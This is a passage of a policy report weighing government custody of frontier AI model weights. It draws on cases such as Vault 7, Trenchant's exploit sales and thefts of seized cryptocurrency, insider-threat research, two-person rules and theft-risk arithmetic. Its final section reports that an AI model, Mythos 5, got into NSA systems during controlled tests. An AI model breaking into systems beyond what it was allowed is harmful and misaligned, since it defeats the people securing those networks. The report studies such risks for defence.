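On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about CIA hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The best evidence on how the agency lost the material is the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which an internal team wrote for the agency's leaders that October. The report became public through a criminal trial. Prosecutors used it as evidence, and Sen. Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

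The CIA's task force called Vault 7 the largest data loss in the agency's history. It concluded that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in spring 2016. The range is so wide because the agency had not been recording what people did on the network. If the network had held a one-terabyte model, the agency could not have told from this estimate whether the stolen data was large enough to include all of it.

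The stolen tools were on a development network separate from the CIA's main computer system. Users shared administrator passwords, could see old data indefinitely, and faced no effective controls on removable drives. The agency had not compartmentalized most of the tools, so someone working on one could reach many others. Nobody noticed the theft for about a year, until WikiLeaks announced it.

The task force found that the network had passed its official certification and met every agency requirement at the time. But managers had put building new tools ahead of security, and no single officer had the power to make sure that every system was secure. Y-12 also had good results on paper while a camera on its fence was broken. A law that only requires a custodian of weights to follow its agency's existing rules could therefore leave the weights badly protected.

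The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the collection's Gold folder, which held the finished versions of the tools. Gold was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools even though Gold held newer ones that were easier to exploit. This suggests that size and extra protection can make model weights safer even on a badly run network. But the top open models are smaller than Gold, and the thief may have copied Gold without giving it to WikiLeaks.

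Prosecutors charged Joshua Schulte, a software engineer who had left the unit after a series of disputes with colleagues. They argued that he had copied backup files and deleted the logs, using administrator access that his managers thought they had removed. A first jury could not agree on the main charges in 2020, but a second convicted him in July 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images. A custodian of weights would have to guard backups as closely as the main copy, and keep its logs where the store's administrators cannot change them.

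The leak also forced the CIA to shut down some intelligence operations, according to a Washington Post report that Schneier quotes in *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*. The task force criticised the unit for having no plan to limit the harm if its tools became public. It recommended keeping exploits, and the people who work on them, in separate groups with access only to what they need. When the findings came out in 2020, a CIA spokesman quoted by SecurityWeek would not discuss them but said the agency worked to adopt the best available technology, and outsiders can't tell how much has changed.

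### An executive who sold exploits

Governments also buy exploits from contractors, who must then protect their own copies. Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and close allies. His background would have looked excellent to anyone vetting him, since he had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency for several years (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*).

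Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted taking eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker under written contracts. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and included regular payments for technical support. His employer lost $35 million. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods.

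Prosecutors referred to the broker in court only as "Company 3". CyberScoop reported that details read aloud at the plea hearing pointed to Operation Zero, which openly says it buys exploits for Russian customers. The Hacker News (2026) credits the journalist Kim Zetter with first making the connection.

TechCrunch, citing court documents and former colleagues, reported that Williams had full access to Trenchant's secure networks and carried the material out on a portable hard drive. When the company learned that one of its products had leaked, it put him in charge of the investigation. He could copy the material from a disconnected network because he was allowed to be in the room with a drive. Requiring a second person to be present might have stopped him, provided that person did not report to him.

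The support payments suggest that an insider can be worth more to a buyer than the file alone. Someone who stole weights could likewise help the buyer run the model or remove its safeguards.

### How the US decides whether to keep a flaw

When a government keeps an exploit secret, its own citizens remain exposed to the flaw the exploit uses. American agencies decide whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. The rules apply to flaws an agency has newly discovered that are not publicly known.

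An agency that finds such a flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either telling the software's maker or keeping the flaw secret. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object. If the agencies cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to a review board with members from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Departments of Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security. The board votes if it cannot reach consensus. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.

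The members consider how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, whether someone else is likely to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence or police work. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If they decide to keep it secret, they must review that decision every year.

A central dispute is how quickly others find a flaw that a government keeps secret. A 2017 RAND study of more than 200 zero-day exploits found that they lasted 6.9 years on average and that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a given year. In the same year, a Harvard study of browsers and phones estimated a rate of 15 to 20 per cent. The higher the rate, the less a government gains from secrecy. Both studies came out before AI models could search for flaws on a large scale, an ability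 that has probably raised the rate.

An agreement with a contractor or a foreign partner can exempt a flaw from the process. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside firm to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it had nothing to submit because it had not bought the technical details. The government's first published figures, which cover 2023, show that it disclosed 39 flaws to product makers, including ten that officials had earlier decided to keep secret. The figures do not include how many flaws it kept. The NSA runs the process's secretariat, though it is one of the agencies with the most to gain from secrecy.

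A government holding a dangerous model could borrow parts of this. A board could decide whether to keep or destroy the weights, with a deadline for each step and a new decision every year. That might prevent another delay like the one over the smallpox stocks. The secretariat would need to be outside the agency that holds the model.

### No patch for stolen weights

Microsoft had already released a fix when the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. WannaCry came 59 days after the fix, and NotPetya 105 days after. Both attacks did so much damage because many organisations had not installed it, but anyone who had was safe from WannaCry. A leaked exploit becomes less useful as people update their machines.

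Nobody can do this for leaked weights. A developer can repair the model on its own servers, but a stolen copy will keep working as it did on the day of the theft. A government could, however, use its own copy to search for flaws in the software that the model could attack, and have the software's makers fix them. This would be similar to the plan that the CIA had failed to prepare. It would take time, and somebody would have to know about the theft. It also would not help if the model's most dangerous ability were designing a pathogen.

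### Seized cryptocurrency

Governments made or bought the hacking tools, but they have seized billions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, which a thief can steal by copying a short secret. A public ledger records which address holds each coin, and anyone who knows the address's private key, a secret number, can send the coins elsewhere. Owners often store the key in a small device called a hardware wallet and back it up as a recovery phrase, usually 12 or 24 words that can recreate the key.

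To secure the coins in a seized cryptocurrency wallet, police must move them to a new address whose key only they know, because an accomplice may have a copy of the recovery phrase. After the transfer, no one can use the old key to spend those coins. Custody of model weights has no equivalent step, because nothing the government does to its own copy will stop the developer's copy from working.

Moving seized cryptocurrency to a new wallet protects it from anyone who knows the old key, but agencies do not always do this. In 2015 Shaun Bridges, a former Secret Service agent, stole about 1,600 seized bitcoin from a government wallet whose key he still knew. Prosecutors had warned the agency that he might have the key, but it did not move the coins. Bridges was already awaiting prison for an earlier bitcoin theft, and he later pleaded guilty to this one too.

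The United States Marshals Service looks after most of what the Justice Department seizes. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the United States Marshals Service's Management of Seized Cryptocurrency* (2022) found its storage and access safeguards adequate. But the department's tracking system could not handle cryptocurrency properly, so staff also used spreadsheets that lacked important inventory controls. The audit reported that the service managed nearly 200 seizures in 2021, worth about $466 million. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported a similar weakness at the Internal Revenue Service in *Improvements Are Needed to Accurately Track and Safeguard Seized Digital Assets* (2025).

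In 2024 the Marshals Service hired a Virginia company, Command Services and Support, to help it sell certain kinds of cryptocurrency. Fortune (2026) reported that the contract was worth $4 million. It also reported that an online investigator known as ZachXBT had accused John Daghita, reportedly the son of the company's chief executive, of controlling funds stolen from government wallets. ZachXBT claimed that Daghita had accidentally revealed this in a Telegram chat.

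French police arrested Daghita on the Caribbean island of Saint Martin on 4 March 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *FBI Nabs Contractor for Allegedly Stealing Crypto From Marshals* (2026) reported that he is accused of stealing more than $46 million. The FBI's director called him a government contractor, but Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the contractor was allegedly his father, and it was unclear whether the son had any access of his own. As of March 2026, nobody had accused the father of a crime, according to PC Gamer's *An alleged crypto thief accused of stealing $46 million* (2026). If the allegation is true, the theft went through a company that the government hired two years after auditors approved its safeguards.

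Prosecutors in Gwangju, South Korea, admitted losing bitcoin they had seized. They had taken 320.88 bitcoin from an illegal gambling site, and DL News reported that they kept them on five hardware wallets in a sealed vault. In August 2025 officials typed the recovery phrases into a fake website, which let a thief take the bitcoin without access to the vault. Park, writing for the Korea Economic Daily, reported that the officials had been checking the balance while handing the job over to colleagues.

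Prosecutors took months to notice the theft. The Block's *Hacker returns $21 million in stolen bitcoin to South Korean authorities* dates the discovery to December, while Financial News (2026) gives 16 January 2026. Prosecutors then traced the coins on the public ledger and got exchanges in South Korea and abroad to block any sale. On 17 February the thief returned all the coins. A later Financial News (2026) article noted that some observers suspected an insider because thieves so rarely return what they steal, but prosecutors had made no such finding and had reportedly arrested nobody by then. They sold the coins the following month for $21.5 million.

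The check to confirm that the bitcoin was still there allowed a thief to take it. A custodian of weights can avoid this mistake by checking only the fingerprint of the encrypted file. But it could not recover stolen weights in the same way the bitcoin was recovered. Prosecutors could see on the ledger where the coins had gone, and the thief needed an exchange to turn them into cash. Stolen weights leave no such public trail, and a thief can use them without anyone's help.

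### Officials who took what their agency held

Two American cases ended in guilty pleas, so their facts are better established than those of the Marshals case. The Justice Department's *Former Secret Service Agent Pleads Guilty to Theft of Cryptocurrency* (2024) concerns Anthony Evans, an agent in Phoenix. In early 2022 he used a hardware wallet from his agency's evidence vault to send himself about $56,000. He had authorised access to the building, and he could move the wallet's contents without taking it out of the vault.

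Patrick Yaroch, a supervisor in the FBI's counterintelligence division, took far more. *Ex-FBI agent pleads guilty in $2.5M cryptocurrency theft scheme* (Key, 2026) reported his guilty plea to wire fraud and money laundering on 5 November 2026. The bureau's systems contained passwords and keys that its investigators had collected. *FBI agent pleads guilty to stealing $2.4 million in crypto* (Greig, 2026) describes how Yaroch used them, starting in December 2024, to take coins from 79 wallets in about 100 transactions. The wallets were connected to 35 FBI cases, and their owners included victims of crime and hackers working for hostile states.

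The government had a copy of the secret but had not confiscated these coins, and the owner still had the original. An agency that copies a model and leaves the developer with its own is in the same position. Rizzo (2026) reports in *Ex-FBI agent stole over $2 million, including crypto from crime victims* that prosecutors told the court Yaroch had routinely searched classified records of cases that were not his. The CIA had similarly left its tools open to its own staff.

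The thefts went on for about a year and a half, although each one appeared on a public ledger. They came to light in July 2026, when Yaroch confessed to an acquaintance at the Justice Department. He faces up to 20 years in prison at his sentencing in March 2027. Splitting the key so that no one person held all of it would have made the thefts much harder.

### Breaches of government networks

Outsiders have also broken into American government networks many times. These breaches are more relevant to a vault for model weights if they reached classified or disconnected systems.

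| Breach | What the intruders reached | Were classified systems affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management, found in 2015 | Records of about 22 million people | No, the records were on unclassified systems |
| SolarWinds, found in 2020 | Networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | None that officials have reported |
| Microsoft SharePoint, July 2025 | Servers of more than 400 organisations, including the nuclear weapons agency | None that officials have reported |
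| US Central Command, 2008 | Military computers | Yes |

The 2015 theft, which American officials attributed to China, matters mainly because of the records taken. They included security clearance applications, with details of applicants' debts, mental health, relatives and foreign contacts. A foreign intelligence service could use these to work out who might be guarding a weight store and how to put pressure on those people. The data will be useful for decades, much longer than most models.

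In the SolarWinds case, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates for a widely used network-monitoring program. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the Russians then chose which ones to explore. FireEye, a private security firm, discovered the intrusion in December 2020, months after it began, while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. The victims included the Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories. The department reported that the malicious code had reached only its business networks. The intruders could not have remotely entered a weight store with no outside connection, but such a store would still need software updates from a supplier, and those updates could carry malicious code.

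The NNSA was a victim again in July 2025, when attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. The Energy Department said the effect was minimal because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaws. CSO, a security publication, later reported that a foreign attacker had used the same flaws to get into the Kansas City plant that makes most non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Its sources thought the plant's production systems were probably isolated from the office network. Microsoft's first fix had been incomplete, and attackers had stolen keys that could let them back into a server even after its owner installed the complete fix.

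These three cases mildly support using a disconnected vault, since separation seems to have protected the most sensitive systems each time, but the 2008 breach is a counterexample. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on a flash drive, which somebody plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East. The code spread through both classified and unclassified systems. The Pentagon banned flash drives for a time and spent more than a year cleaning up. A disconnected weight store cannot ban drives altogether, because the weights have to arrive on one.

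Agencies also have an interest in reporting that an intrusion stopped at the office network. Outsiders rarely see the evidence, and an intelligence service that reached a classified system would try to leave no trace.

### Losses that become public

The cases in this record are known because someone revealed them. The Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks published what they had, Yaroch confessed, and the suspect in the Marshals case allegedly boasted. The CIA's task force wrote that if the thief had quietly given the tools to a foreign state, "we might still be unaware of the loss", and that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's operational systems.

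Successes are even less visible, because an agency that has kept its exploits safe for twenty years does not announce it. Nobody publishes how many such collections exist, so it is impossible to calculate a failure rate from two famous losses. Suppose, for illustration, that ten comparable collections had existed for twenty years each. Two losses would then mean a 1 per cent chance of loss per collection per year, or about 2 per cent over the two years in which a model might be worth stealing. If three out of four thefts had stayed secret, there would have been eight losses, and the two-year risk would be about 8 per cent. Both assumptions are guesses, and changing either could change the estimate substantially.

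The record is more informative about how stores fail. Weights kept in an encrypted file that nobody opens would avoid many of the weaknesses at the CIA and Trenchant, where staff worked on the tools every day, but a model in regular use would share them. A theft of weights might also never come to light, because a state or criminal group would have good reason to use them privately and publish nothing.

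## Insider risk in government agencies

Insiders took the CIA's hacking tools and Trenchant's exploits, and an FBI supervisor stole cryptocurrency using passwords from the bureau's own files. Each of them had held a job that required a security clearance, the permission to handle secrets that a government grants after investigating a person's background. A government store of weights would also depend on cleared people. Researchers have studied cleared people who betrayed that trust, and auditors have examined the programmes that agencies run to catch them, but neither group knows how many were never caught.

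### Americans who spied

A Pentagon research centre has collected data on American spies since the 1980s. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses the centre's database to analyse 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. A few were never convicted because they defected, died or received immunity. Herbig counts 138 people who held a security clearance when they began, and another 21 who had an accomplice with access to secrets.

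Three-quarters of the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later passed information before anyone stopped them. Money was a motive for only 28 per cent and divided loyalties for 22 per cent. Sixty-eight per cent received no payment, and half were 40 or older. An agency that looked mainly for young employees with debts would therefore miss many of them.

Sixty per cent of this recent group volunteered and the rest were recruited, two in five of them by a relative or friend. Prosecutors allege that in the 1980s Marta Velazquez recruited Ana Montes, a friend from graduate school, to spy for Cuba. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba and spied for about 17 years. Herbig recounts that Cuban trainers gave both women practice polygraph (lie detector) tests.

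Known spies are very rare among people with security clearances. Of the known spies who began between 1990 and 2015, 37 held clearances, or about 1.4 a year. Roughly four million Americans have held clearances in recent years, so about one clearance holder in 2.8 million becomes a known spy each year. The true rate must be higher, since some spies escape notice. It would probably be higher still among the custodians of a famous AI model, because foreign intelligence services would target them, whereas most people with clearances never handle anything so valuable.

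The share of offenders with no clearance rose from 18 per cent in the earliest group to 43 per cent in the latest. This is poor evidence that vetting improved, because over the same period the authorities began to treat more offences as espionage, including illegal exports, which people outside government can commit.

### Warning signs that nobody acted on

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws lessons for nuclear sites from failures at intelligence agencies, armies, banks, casinos and drug makers. Bunn and Sagan chose the cases to illustrate mistakes, so the guide is better evidence of how insiders succeed than of how often they do. They point out that insiders carried out or helped with every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known.

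Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the insiders had worried a supervisor or co-worker beforehand. In 92 per cent of cases the sabotage followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. The study covered only saboteurs, though, and many employees who worry their colleagues or suffer a setback at work never sabotage anything.

Reporting a colleague is unpleasant and slow. Before Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, fellow officers had heard him justify suicide bombing, yet every formal evaluation he received was positive. Removing him would have required a long and cumbersome procedure, and he was about to transfer to another base anyway.

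**The anthrax letters.** In autumn 2001 somebody posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught the disease and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland. Its genetic tests linked the spores to a flask in his care, and he had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night before the letters went out. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. Bunn and Sagan consider his guilt the best available explanation, and think he wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat more than he wanted to kill.

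No court tested that conclusion. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Other people had access to the flask, and some colleagues doubted that Ivins could have prepared the powder unnoticed. The FBI had spent years pursuing a different scientist, Steven Hatfill, who received a settlement worth $5.8 million.

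Whether or not Ivins sent the letters, the army failed to vet him properly. A panel of behavioural experts who reviewed his medical records reported in 2011 that he had a long history of mental illness and had told a counsellor in 2000 about a plan to poison a young woman. The army could have obtained this information but did not pursue it, and the laboratory let him work alone with anthrax. He also helped the FBI analyse the spores, much as Williams later led the search for Trenchant's leak.

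In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of documents about American surveillance. He had been a system administrator, so moving files was part of his work. The New York Times reported that he used a cheap program to copy the documents automatically. According to an NSA memo, a colleague had typed his own password into Snowden's computer, which let Snowden capture it and reach more material. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords.

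Reuters reported that the NSA had not installed its latest leak-detection software in Hawaii because the network there was too slow to run it. The New York Times reported that a CIA supervisor suspected Snowden in 2009 of trying to open files without permission, and that the supervisor's warning never reached the NSA. The CIA denied filing such a report.

Snowden said he acted because he believed the surveillance was wrong, and an appeals court later ruled that Congress had not authorised one of the programmes he revealed. Someone guarding a model could likewise discover that officials were misusing it. A lawful way to report the misuse to a court or legislature would give that person an alternative to leaking, and they could report it without taking the weights.

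Jack Teixeira was a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard when the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He had posted classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, to small groups on the chat service Discord, apparently to impress friends. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year prison sentence.

In September 2022, supervisors caught Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman who leaked classified documents online, taking notes on classified intelligence. The following month they told him to stop looking into material he did not need for his job, but in January 2023 a colleague saw him viewing such material again. The Air Force inspector general found that a few people in his unit deliberately withheld details about his conduct from security officials, partly because they thought the officials might overreact. Night staff sometimes worked alone for hours,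 and the unit had no controls on what they printed. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

A custodian of weights could remove several of these opportunities by barring anyone from working alone, keeping administrators from accessing the files, and sending reports about staff to an office outside their chain of command. It would still need supervisors willing to use that office. Teixeira's supervisors had seen him break the rules more than once and did not fully report it.

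### When a theft takes two people

The two-person rule is meant to stop an insider even when every warning has failed. As an illustration, suppose 100 people have access to readable weights and each has a 0.1 per cent chance every year of trying to steal them. This rate is deliberately pessimistic, since it is thousands of times the rate of known spies among people with clearances. The chance that nobody tries in a given year is 0.999^100, or about 90.5 per cent, so the chance of at least one attempt is about 9.5 per cent.

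Now suppose no one can steal the weights alone, but any two people can do it together. One hundred people can form 4,950 pairs. If everyone decides independently, the chance that both members of a particular pair are willing is one in a million, so the chance that the staff includes at least two willing people is about 0.5 per cent. The chance of a theft would be lower, because those people would also have to find each other.

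People who work together do not decide independently whether to steal. A would-be thief can recruit a friend, and a pay cut or an unpopular order can anger a whole team at once. The table compares a staff of 100 with a staff of ten when the model includes both possibilities.

| Assumption | 100 staff, one thief is enough | 100 staff, two are needed | 10 staff, one thief is enough | 10 staff, two are needed |
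|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides independently, with a 0.1% chance each | 9.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.004% |
| Each willing person asks one friend, who has a 10% chance of agreeing | 9.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| A shared grievance raises everyone's chance to 1% | 63% | 26% | 9.6% | 0.4% |

A grievance that makes each person ten times as likely to be willing to steal makes a willing pair more than 50 times as likely. Reducing the number of people with access lowers the risk in every case, and by a larger proportion when a theft requires two people. The model omits one benefit of the two-person rule, which is that a thief who needs help may ask someone who reports the request.

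Conspiracies are common enough to matter. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, in which conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes and guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts. Yet when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, and none gave that rating to a group of insiders.

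A rule that requires two people to act together can fail if both are coerced. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The gang held both managers' families hostage and forced the two men to help. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Background checks cannot prevent this kind of coercion. A custodian could make it harder by keeping key holders' names secret and basing the holders in different cities.

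Staff can break rules together for much more ordinary reasons. An investigation before protesters broke into the Y-12 uranium plant in 2012 found that the plant's guard contractor had cheated on mock attacks for years. Managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target, and several participants reported that defenders had disabled the sensors that recorded hits on them. Many people had to go along with the cheating, and each of them had something to gain. The contractor had collected $2.2 million in performance bonuses.

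Agencies can also adopt the two-person rule without applying it properly. The NSA announced one for system administrators after Snowden's leak, but a 2016 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not consistently secured the server racks in its data centres. Bunn and Sagan describe tests of 120 types of tamper-evident seal, in which testers could defeat every type without being caught by the usual inspection, in about five minutes on average, so a custodian that seals its encrypted drives would still need guards and cameras around them.

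### Audits of the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill would send weights to the Energy Department, which has more than 13,000 federal employees and more than 120,000 contractor employees. The department already uses some of the strictest personnel controls in government. People who work with nuclear weapons and certain materials must pass ongoing checks of their mental health, drug use and reliability. Some tasks require two authorised people to keep each other, or the item they are guarding, in view.

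In 2014 the department added a programme to bring together warnings about possible insider threats. *Nuclear Security* (2023), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit, examined how well the programme worked at eight nuclear weapons sites. Auditors reviewed documents, interviewed staff and compared the programme with the government's minimum standards. They found that the department had not put seven required measures in place. Outside reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations since 2015, but the department did not formally track its responses. Defense One (2023) reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had identified four of the seven gaps in a March 2022 memo.

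Part of the problem was that nobody ran the whole programme. Its senior official worked in the security office, while the counterintelligence office analysed the reports and answered separately to the energy secretary. The budget set aside no money for the contractors at the weapons sites to do their part. The DOE Office of Inspector General also examined whether the department had a single centre for assessing insider threats, and made six recommendations in *The Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023).

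In December 2024 the department issued a new order that put the analysis centre under the programme's senior official and gave local working groups 14 detailed duties in place of four vague ones. By spring 2026, GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations. The two that remain open are about tracking outside findings and deciding how much money and staff the programme needs.

Most of the closures are based on the text of the new order, which shows that officials now have clearer instructions, but only realistic tests could show whether the programme would catch a disloyal employee. The department took ten years to write those instructions, whereas the Senate bill would give it 90 days to set up its AI testing programme.

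### Staff cuts and hurried access

Stable staffing matters because sabotage often follows a setback at work. In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed up to 350 employees of its nuclear weapons agency, according to the Associated Press, and reversed nearly all the dismissals within days. That October the agency sent about 1,400 people home without pay during a government shutdown. There is no public evidence that any of these employees stole anything, and no public audit appears to have measured the effect on security.

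Foreign intelligence services saw an opportunity in the wider federal cuts. In April 2025 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that these services were posing as consulting firms and recruiters to approach current and former officials. The following month prosecutors charged Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division, with trying to pass secrets to a foreign government. They said he had written that he disagreed with the administration's values.

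Leaders can also grant access before vetting is complete. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered immediate interim Top Secret clearances, lasting up to six months, for selected White House staff whose vetting was incomplete. In April, NPR reported that two members of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had accounts on networks that held nuclear secrets. The Energy Department said nobody had ever activated the accounts. A custody law could require full vetting before anyone enters a weight enclave and bar officials from waiving that requirement on their own authority.

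### Clearances compared with private vetting

A government has several ways to check and deter its staff that a private company lacks.

| Measure | Government agency | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Can search government and intelligence records | Relies on lawful private sources and what applicants disclose |
| Polygraph | Can require it for some jobs | Federal law forbids it in most cases |
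| Monitoring | Can check records continuously and watch classified computers | Can watch its own systems, within state privacy laws |
| Criminal penalties | Espionage laws, with sentences up to life or death in the gravest cases | Mainly trade secret law, with up to 15 years for theft that benefits a foreign government |

The polygraph is probably the least useful of these advantages. In 2003 the National Research Council illustrated the problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. If examiners made the test strict enough to catch eight of the spies, nearly 1,600 honest employees would fail too. If they relaxed it so that only about 40 honest employees failed, eight of the spies would pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed his polygraph tests. Robert Hanssen, who sold secrets to Moscow from inside the FBI, avoided jobs that required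 a polygraph. He also searched the bureau's database for his own name to see if anyone suspected him.

Criminal law also applies to company staff. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Colleagues can help an insider without knowing that anything is wrong. According to prosecutors, a coworker scanned Ding's badge at the office door while he was in China, which made him appear to be at work.

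The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant to give companies something close to clearances. It sorts every job into one of five tiers by how much access the job gives to the most sensitive models.

| Tier | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic background checks, a confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
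| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and with people who know them, notice of travel, and acceptance that some actions need a second person's approval |
| 5 | Also special rules for custodians of weights, the closest monitoring, and restrictions after leaving the company |

Companies would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Only tier 5 staff could enter the secure rooms without an escort. The rooms would have a two-person rule, and any operation on the weights would also need two approvals, at least one from a tier 5 custodian. The draft also reproduces government advice to rotate these duties, which gives two people less time to become close enough to plan a theft.

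The task force calls this the closest companies can feasibly come to government clearances. The draft leaves open whether it is enough. Possible remedies include classified contracts, shared intelligence and new laws. Screening staff in foreign offices and monitoring employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois, are also unsolved problems.

Government custody is one way to get stronger vetting, but a government could also vet a company's custodians and leave the weights where they are, as Mitch and colleagues suggest. Governments already vet defence contractors' staff this way. The drawback is that officials would gain some power over whom the company could employ.

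### What strict vetting costs

A Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in early 2025, and generally only American citizens can get one. The citizenship requirement would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. The think tank MacroPolo found that, of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38 per cent earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become American citizens, but having relatives abroad can still slow or block a clearance.

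People who qualify give up a good deal of privacy, and an investigation can badly hurt an innocent person. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, spent nine months in solitary confinement after prosecutors accused him of stealing nuclear weapon designs. They never proved he was a spy. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets, and the judge apologised for his treatment.

Harsh security can increase insider risk by creating grievances. Bunn and Sagan recommend dropping pointless rules, dealing with bullying managers and giving staff an effective complaints procedure, all of which are fairly cheap. They also quote one security specialist's estimate that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are useless or harmful.

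Staffing costs depend heavily on what the government wants to do with the model. A store that keeps an encrypted file offline might need only ten or so custodians, none of whom would have to be AI researchers. A testing programme would need researchers who could work directly with the weights, and would have to recruit them from a small group whom AI companies pay very well.

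## Whether government custody lowers risk or concentrates it

Even a government store with ten carefully vetted custodians is another place from which the weights could be stolen, so whether custody lowers the risk of theft depends on what happens to the developer's copy. The government could also use the model itself, so custody could prevent theft and still leave citizens less safe.

### The arithmetic of theft

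If the government takes a copy and the developer keeps its own, the weights are safe only while both copies are. Call the developer's yearly theft risk d and the government's g, and assume that the two are independent. The chance that somebody steals at least one copy in a year is then:

1 − (1 − d)(1 − g)

With d at 10 per cent and g at 2 per cent, this comes to 11.8 per cent. A better government vault would bring the total closer to 10 per cent. In practice the two risks would also overlap, since an intelligence service might use the same software flaw against both stores, and this would make the increase smaller. Neither effect can bring the total below 10 per cent, because the developer's copy is as exposed as before.

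Now suppose the developer has to delete its copies, and there is a probability r that a residual copy survives. If that copy is as easy to steal as the original was, it adds a yearly risk of rd, and the total becomes 1 − (1 − g)(1 − rd). Custody helps only if this is less than d, which means:

g < d(1 − r) / (1 − rd)

With d at 10 per cent and r at 50 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. The government's store would have to be nearly twice as safe as the developer's to break even. The table keeps d at 10 per cent and varies the chance of a residual copy.

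| Chance that a residual copy survives | Custody helps if the government's yearly theft risk is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The limit also depends on where the residual copy is. A forgotten drive in a cupboard may be safer than the original because nobody knows to look for it, but a copy on a poorly secured rented server may be much less safe. If the server copy's yearly theft risk were 20 per cent, a 50 per cent chance that it exists would add 10 percentage points of risk, which even a perfectly secure vault could not offset. A 2 per cent chance of losing a copy during the handover would also lower the first year's limit from 5.3 to about 3.3 per cent.

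### Finding real numbers

These inputs are illustrative because nobody has published measurements of d, g or r for a frontier model. Independent testers could help compare d and g by attacking both stores with the same budget and time limit. Their results would show which store is stronger, but not the yearly risk of theft. No tester can imitate a state that spends $1 billion over several years.

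Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, which draws on reporting by The Economist, reports that Mythos 5 got into NSA systems during controlled tests. A controlled test can give the attacker advantages that a real thief would lack, and weights stored offline would be harder to reach. But the NSA is among the agencies best equipped to protect a secret, so an official who puts g at 1 per cent should have to justify that figure.

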